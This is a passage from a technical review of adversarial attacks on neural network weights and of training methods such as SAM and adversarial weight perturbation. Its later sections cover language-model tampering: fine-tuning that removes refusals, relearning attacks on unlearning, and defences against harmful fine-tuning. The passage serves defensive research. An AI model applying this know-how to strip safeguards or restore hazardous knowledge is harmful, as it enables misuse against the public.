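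The result of a comparison also depends on how researchers run the rival defence. Duan and colleagues ran the published code of Aegis, a defence against flipped bits, and found that it lowered ResNet32's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17.20 points, whereas the original Aegis paper reported a drop of 1.26 points. They disclose the discrepancy and present the result as their own reproduction. Until someone explains the discrepancy, we can't infer much about Aegis at its best from a comparison with this version.

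On ImageNet, ParDef also lowered the PGD success rate for a vision transformer, the 22-million-parameter DeiT-Small, from 52.6% to 16.3% at a radius of 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.8%. The strongest attack used on the other models was not repeated on the vision transformers, so 16.3% is probably too favourable to ParDef.

### Large language models

No published work seems to compare large language models under weight PGD in a fixed box. The closest work attacks the weights by fine-tuning or perturbs them at random.

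Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well 21 openly available language models keep refusing harmful requests after someone tampers with them, mostly by further training. An attack counts only if it lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10% of its original value, and no radius limits the attack. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different attack settings and kept the most harmful result within the 10% limit.

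For every model, this search found at least one attack that removed most of its safeguards. Some defences looked useful against a deliberately weakened attack. On one 8-billion-parameter model, a tuned defence lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weak attack, but every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82 under the strong one. Another defence reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. A weak attack or poor clean performance can thus make a defence look better than it is, for large models as well as small classifiers.

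Experiments with random weight noise are closer to the box-constrained setting. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many steps. The researchers added noise to each weight in proportion to its size, as happens on analogue chips. They used the same draw of noise throughout a benchmark, so each test simulates one faulty chip.

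The accuracy curves cross here as well. Without noise, the ordinary models were more accurate than the diffusion models. They had lost that lead by the time the noise reached 10% of each weight's size, and at 30% they trailed by 20 to 45 points on all eight benchmarks. The AUC would therefore be higher for the ordinary models over a short range of noise levels and higher for the diffusion models over a long one.

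The amount of computation at run time also matters. In tests with part of the computation on analogue chips, Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model, fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on school mathematics problems, losing 32% of its original score. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B lost 40% of its score with 64 steps, 11% with 256 and 4% with 512. Going from 64 to 512 steps raised the time per answer from 0.73 to 5.58 seconds. Feng and colleagues give no time for Llama, so it is unclear from their figures which model is more robust for equal computation.

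Llama also trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as LLaDA. Feng and colleagues argue that since LLaDA had the advantage despite less training, its way of generating text is responsible. But Springer and colleagues found that longer training itself made models more sensitive to noise, which could also explain the difference. Feng and colleagues have better evidence from small models that they matched in size and training. At 125 million parameters, noise raised the ordinary model's loss by 0.75% and the diffusion model's by 0.19%. The ordinary model's loss was still slightly lower after the increase, 3.207 against 3.242, because it had started lower.

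Neither experiment shows how these models would rank under a worst-case attack. Attacking a model with 8 billion parameters would take 64 GB of memory for weights and gradients: 16 GB for the trained weights in a 16-bit format, 32 GB for a 32-bit attacked copy, and 16 GB for 16-bit gradients. With short texts and small batches, this fits on a single large data-centre GPU, so memory is not a serious obstacle. The evaluator would have to subtract each benchmark's chance level from its scores, such as 50% for questions with two possible answers and almost nothing for mathematics problems with free-form answers.

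## Training networks against the attack

Researchers can make a network withstand altered images by training it on them. PGD alters each batch, and the training step then lowers the loss on the altered images. The equivalent problem for weights is

min over w of [ max over a in S of L(w + a) ]

Training against the attack looks for weights w that keep the loss on a batch, L(w + a), low for every change a that the attack can make within the allowed region S. Suppose that one minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 10,000 along some weight, and another has a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 100. If the attack can move that weight by 0.01, the loss rises to 0.60 at the first minimum and to 0.125 at the second. The second minimum is therefore the better solution when training against the attack, although the first is better in ordinary training.

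### Two opposite steps on the same weights

An attack on the weights changes the same values that training updates. Büchel and colleagues point out that if training continues from the attacked weights and lowers the same loss that the attack raised, the training step reverses the attack and the network learns nothing. This problem doesn't arise with altered images, because that attack changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone.

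The result can be even worse when the attack step and the training step differ in length. Take a single weight with the loss w²/2, an attack that moves it by 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01. If training continues from the attacked value, each update turns w into 0.99 · (w + 0.01). A weight that starts at 0.5 moves away from the minimum at zero, reaching 0.81 after 100 updates and settling near 0.99, where each training step is as long as the attack step before it.

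The fix is to compute the gradient at the attacked value but apply it to the original one. Each update then changes w to w − 0.01 · (w + 0.01) while w is positive. The weight falls to 0.18 after 100 updates and is within 0.0001 of the minimum after 500.

Tsai and colleagues tried what they call naive adversarial weight training on MNIST, with a radius of 0.01. The resulting network scored between 10% and 14% at every attack radius they tested, while the ordinary network scored 70.32% at the smallest radius, 0.001. They do not report the first network's accuracy without an attack, but it had probably learned almost nothing. All six of its scores are even whole percentages, as they would be if it were tested on only 50 images, so the differences between them may well be chance.

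They conclude that running the attack inside training is not effective. One reason they give is that the worst case is hard to find, because the loss is not a concave function of the weights. The same is true of attacks on images, where such training works. The other is that the two steps conflict, but returning to the original weights resolves this. They do not describe their update in enough detail to show whether they returned to the original weights.

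The radius could also explain the failure. At 0.01, it is between 5% and 21% of a typical initial weight, depending on the layer. Wu and colleagues, whose training method works, got their best results when the change to each layer was 0.1% to 0.5% of the length of its weights. Tsai and colleagues therefore allowed changes roughly 10 to 40 times as large as the upper end of that range. At this radius, the attack makes even a fully trained ordinary network give every image the same label. A gradient computed at such weights probably helps the network undo the shared label much more than it helps it tell a 3 from an 8.

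### Applying the gradient to the original weights

Wu and colleagues train networks to resist altered images, and perturb the weights as an additional step. For each batch, their method, adversarial weight perturbation, works as follows:

1. Alter the images with ten steps of PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on these images with respect to the weights, and move each layer along it by a change v, up to the layer's limit.
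3. Compute a new gradient at w + v.
4. Take a training step with this gradient, then subtract v.

The last step, with learning rate η, is

w ← (w + v) − η · ∇L(w + v) − v = w − η · ∇L(w + v)

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which researchers introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, uses the same rule on unaltered images. It takes one ℓ2 step of length ρ along the gradient g and then updates the original weights:

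w ← w − η · ∇L( w + ρ · g/‖g‖₂ )

SAM favours flat regions because it approximately lowers L + ρ‖g‖₂, the loss plus a penalty on its steepness. For a small ρ, the gradient at the perturbed weights is about g + ρ · Hg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss at the original weights and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The second term is exactly the gradient of the penalty ρ‖g‖₂.

Büchel and colleagues doubt that the gradient at the attacked weights always leads to a flatter region. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, supports using this gradient if the attack finds the true worst change, that change is unique, and the allowed changes do not depend on w. The gradient is then equal to the gradient of the worst-case loss. A real attack finds only an approximate worst case, so the gradient is approximate too.

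The theorem's last condition fails for a relative box, which widens as a weight grows. Suppose the attack has moved a positive weight w to the upper end of its interval, (1 + ζ)w. Increasing w by 0.01 then increases the attacked weight by 0.01 · (1 + ζ), so the correct gradient is 1 + ζ times the gradient at the attacked weight. At the lower end, the factor is 1 − ζ. With ζ = 0.1, leaving out this correction changes each gradient entry by only about 10%. Büchel and colleagues include the correction in their method.

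Batch size affects what SAM flattens, because each batch has its own perturbation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain that SAM with one example per batch is thought to reduce the sum of the curvatures, which determines the average damage from random noise. With the full dataset in every batch, SAM reduces the largest curvature instead. Training with small batches may therefore protect more against random noise than against a shared worst-case attack.

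Wu and colleagues found that weight perturbation made networks more resistant to altered images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD alone had 52.79% accuracy under a 20-step input attack at its best checkpoint, and adding weight perturbation raised this to 55.39%. By the end of training, the network without weight perturbation had overfitted and fallen to 44.44%, while the one with it still scored 54.73%. Random weight changes gave almost no improvement at sizes up to 30% of the norm of a layer's weights, and larger ones made the network worse.

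### Keeping the ordinary loss in the objective

SAM and adversarial weight perturbation use only the gradient at the attacked weights. If the attack ruins the network on some batch, the update for that batch is computed entirely at the ruined weights. Other methods also include the loss at the original weights in the objective.

Büchel and colleagues minimise

L(w) + β · KL( f(w), f(w + a) )

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, weighted by β, is the divergence between the outputs of the original and attacked networks. The attack maximises this divergence from a random start. Because the divergence does not depend on the labels, the trainer can vary β to trade accuracy against stability.

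On Fashion-MNIST, the attack with ζ = 0.1 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 17.50%, but reduced the accuracy of a network trained with β = 0.1 only from 91.97% to 78.41%. The second network appears to have been trained against the same kind of attack, which would favour it. In a separate test with a cross-entropy attack, though, networks trained with this method withstood larger changes than those trained with the other methods compared. Training with the method also increased the number of predictions on speech commands and heart recordings that could be certified using interval bounds. Such a proof is better evidence than another attack, because training could have made the network hard to attack without making it robust.

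The advantage is smaller for random errors. The table shows mean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when the errors in each weight had a standard deviation of 30% or 70% of the weight's size. "Noise training" computes each gradient at randomly perturbed weights and uses it to update the original weights.

| Training | No noise | 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.30% | 82.70% | 36.93% |
| Noise training | 92.00% | 91.01% | 78.48% |
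| Adversarial weight perturbation | 92.35% | 89.88% | 65.38% |
| Divergence loss | 92.11% | 89.64% | 79.39% |
| Divergence loss and noise training | 91.88% | 91.25% | 84.19% |

Noise training did about as well as the divergence loss and needs no attack. Combining the two helped at the higher noise level but added only a quarter of a point at 30%. With two trained networks per method, differences of about a point are weak evidence that one method is better.

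Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary loss by averaging over every point that the attack visits:

( L(w + a₀) + L(w + a₁) + … + L(w + a_K) ) / (K + 1)

The attack starts at a₀ = 0, so the first term is the ordinary loss. With K = 1, the update uses the average of the gradients at the original and attacked weights. SAM computes the same two gradients but uses the first only to find the perturbation.

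To compare the two approaches, they tested each trained network with their multi-step attack. The first two rows give accuracy and mean average precision, and the others give BLEU.

| Task and radius | Ordinary | SAM | Adversarial weight perturbation | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.00002 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| VOC, 0.0001 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| English–Vietnamese, 0.0005 | 6.66 | 27.93 | 28.68 | 28.59 |
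| German–English, 0.0005 | 24.89 | 30.10 | 30.04 | 31.63 |

All three methods do much better than ordinary training, so the failure on MNIST was not inherent in training against a weight attack. Averaging does not make the network clearly more robust than training with a single perturbation does. Without an attack, averaging scored best on all four tasks, although it led SAM by only about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

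Averaging may also make training more stable. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews, SAM and adversarial weight perturbation did not converge at any setting they tried. Training with the averaged loss converged and raised accuracy from 92.03% to 92.78%. The stated ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 for that run is probably a misprint for an ℓ2 radius, because it is larger than nearly all of BERT's weights.

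Tsai and colleagues avoid the attack by adding their margin bound to the loss as a penalty. The bound is a formula in the original weights, so the trainer can differentiate it directly, without perturbing the weights and then restoring them. But the bound is very loose. By the earlier estimate, a radius of 0.01 in the first layer alone gives a bound of about 600 at the start of training, while the cross-entropy of a network that guesses among ten classes is 2.3. At full strength, the penalty would be far larger than the ordinary loss. In their best MNIST network, its coefficient was 0.0125, which reduces 600 to 7.5. Training can then lower the penalty by shrinking the weights while still learning to predict the labels. This helps explain why training worked with a radius of 0.01 in the bound but failed with the same radius in the attack.

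### Ordinary training first

Early in training, a network has little accuracy to lose, and a perturbation can prevent it from learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore set K to 0 at first, which gives ordinary training. They started the attack at epoch 10 of 200 on CIFAR-10, but only at epoch 30 of 70 for German–English translation and epoch 35 of 52 for English–Vietnamese. For BERT they used it from the beginning, because the model was already pretrained. Büchel and colleagues also started from a pretrained network in their experiments with simulated analogue memory.

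Yu and colleagues use the loss to determine when adversarial weight perturbation starts. Their method perturbs the weights to raise the loss only on altered images whose loss is still below a threshold, and it stops when none remain. Early in training, nearly every image is above the threshold, so the method hardly perturbs the weights. Later, it perturbs them only enough to raise the loss on easy images to the threshold.

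On CIFAR-10, this raised a wide ResNet's accuracy against 20-step PGD to 62.87%, from 58.57% with the method of Wu and colleagues. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, an input attack that uses a different loss, accuracy rose only from 55.78% to 56.62%. Much of the larger gain may therefore be specific to the cross-entropy loss used in training.

A warm-up is not always necessary. Watts and colleagues used SAM throughout the pretraining of small language models, with a radius of 0.05 for the whole network. Even an untrained network seems able to learn if the perturbation is small enough.

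### How strong the attack should be

For German–English translation, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the starting point at a radius of 0.0006. They measured BLEU without an attack, and ordinary training scored 35.32.

| Attack steps K | Zero start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.69 | 35.59 |
| 2 | 35.88 | 35.73 |
| 3 | 35.81 | 35.65 |

Two steps gave the best scores with either start, and the zero start scored higher than the random start at every K. The random start placed the first point at the full radius, so the objective, if it was otherwise unchanged, no longer included the loss at the original weights. This may be why the random start scored lower.

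With two steps, the score was 35.72 at a radius of 0.0004, 35.88 at 0.0006 and 35.86 at 0.0008. With one step, the scores were 35.68, 35.83 and 35.74. The middle radius was best both times, but the differences are tiny. Zhang and colleagues list two scores for one step from zero at 0.0006, 35.83 in the comparison of radii and 35.69 elsewhere. These differ by twice as much as the scores for two steps and three, so the experiment does not establish that two is better.

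Wu and colleagues' experiments show the harm from a large radius more clearly. When each layer's weights could change by up to 2% of their length, the loss surface was flattest, but accuracy under the input attack fell on both training and test images. Yu and colleagues also found that large weight perturbations lowered resistance to altered images. They suggest that the network has to use capacity to withstand the weight changes.

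Wu and colleagues got almost the same robustness when they trained with 1, 5 and 10 attack steps on the weights. In an evaluation, however, one step can badly underestimate the worst case, and the reported accuracy is then too high. A weak attack matters less in training because its result is used only to choose a direction for one small update. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained with batches of 128 and one attack step, which gives about 74,000 separate perturbations between epoch 10 and epoch 200. If one of them misses a damaging direction, a later one may find it.

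A stronger attack can make a training step less useful because it is more likely to push the network to weights where the gradient no longer helps separate the classes. But training against many weak attacks does not guarantee robustness against a strong one, as the earlier comparison of one-step and multi-step attacks on ResNet-101 showed. The final test therefore needs a much stronger attack than the one used in training.

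The benefit also depends on which layers are changed in training and in the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained an English–Vietnamese model against changes to all its layers, and an attack on the last decoder layer still lowered its BLEU score to 17.36. Training against changes to that layer alone raised the score under the same attack to 30.01. But under an attack on the whole model, this training gave a score of 12.34, compared with 16.54 for ordinary training. Both attacks changed at most 100 weights, a setting in which Zhang and colleagues' results have been hard to reconcile with others, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

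### The cost in gradient passes

Most of the extra computation goes into calculating more gradients for each update. In the table, K is the number of attack steps on the weights.

| Method | Gradient passes per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or noise training | 1 |
| SAM | 2 |
| Averaged loss | K + 1 |
| Divergence loss | About K + 2 |
| Margin bound | 1, plus the bound |
| Ten-step input attack | 11 |
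| Ten-step input attack with adversarial weight perturbation | 12 |

The averaged loss takes only K + 1 passes because each gradient is used both to choose the next attack step and in the average. The divergence loss requires a pass through both the original and the attacked network after the attack ends. Büchel and colleagues say, more loosely, that the attack multiplies training time by the number of attack steps, and report that a single step gives good results.

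Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time, close to what one extra pass for every eleven would add. The increase is small because training already includes the slow input attack. Adding the same single step to ordinary training doubles the training time. For the margin bound, Tsai and colleagues measured 31% more time per epoch.

Memory is less of a problem. Zhang and colleagues add each gradient to a running sum and then discard it, so they estimate that the method needs less than twice the memory of ordinary training.

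### Recent work on images and language models

Bounded weight changes remain part of adversarial training for image classifiers. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of smoothing with a network that gains channels during training. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 56.94% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.70% for adversarial training of a fixed network. The finished network used about the same computation and had 21% fewer parameters. The fixed network was trained without smoothing, so the 5.2-point gain includes the effect of smoothing. Wu and colleagues gained 2.6 points on a similar network from weight perturbation alone.

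For language models, the main purpose has changed. Developers routinely fine-tune a model or round its weights after pretraining, and either can damage abilities it already has. Watts and colleagues treat such a modification as a weight change Δ. When the gradient is small, the loss on the original data rises by about

½ · ‖Δ‖₂² · κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. At pretraining time nobody knows that direction, so they use SAM to reduce curvature in general.

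They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters and fine-tuned them on five datasets. In one comparison, two 60-million-parameter models, one pretrained ordinarily and the other with SAM, were fine-tuned to the same loss on a dataset of computer code. Loss on the original data rose by 0.5 for the ordinary model and by 0.1 for the SAM model. SAM used twice as much computation for the same number of tokens. Using that extra computation to train the ordinary model on more tokens would probably not have closed the gap, because ordinary models became more fragile as they saw more tokens, a result Springer and colleagues had also found.

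SAM adds little compute if developers use it only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with SAM on 50 billion more. Compared with the standard recipe for that last stage, the model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40% less after rounding to 4 bits. The second gradient pass for those tokens adds only about 1% to the total training compute. Part of the benefit is available without SAM, since a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay of the learning rate also reduced forgetting in the smaller models.

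Fine-tuning soon leaves the region that SAM searches. With the usual optimiser, AdamW, an early step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, one step on 60 million weights has an ℓ2 length of about 0.08, which is more than the training radius of 0.05. The method works only if the loss stays fairly flat well beyond that radius. The experiments suggest that it does, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

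Those experiments measured general abilities. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies SAM to a safety problem. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, by lowering a "forget" loss. An attacker can often restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on a few examples, which raises that loss again. If the attacker's objective is exactly the opposite of the forget loss, relearning is a weight attack on it, and the defence becomes the problem at the start of this section:

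min over w of [ max over ‖a‖₂ ≤ ρ of forget loss(w + a) ]

A real attacker can move the weights any distance. Training against attacks within a small radius can make relearning take more time or compute, but an attacker who keeps fine-tuning may still succeed.

Related defences are meant to preserve a model's refusals when a customer fine-tunes it on harmful examples. One of them, Vaccine, perturbs the model's internal activations rather than its weights during safety training. A weight change ΔW in a layer with input z shifts the layer's output by ΔW · z, so training the model to tolerate shifts of a given size prepares it for weight changes that cause no larger shift. But Vaccine's perturbations can differ from one example to the next, while fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every example, so the defence may prepare the model for combinations of shifts that no single weight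 change could produce.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Vaccine with Booster, a defence that works on the weights by weakening the effect of harmful gradient steps. The combined method runs entirely during the provider's safety training, so it needs no access to the customer's data and adds no computation when the model is in use. The provider must therefore choose the perturbations without knowing how far the customer's fine-tuning will move the weights. As in the tampering tests of Hossain and colleagues, evaluators should try many fine-tuning settings, including learning rates and durations well beyond those the defence's developers expected.
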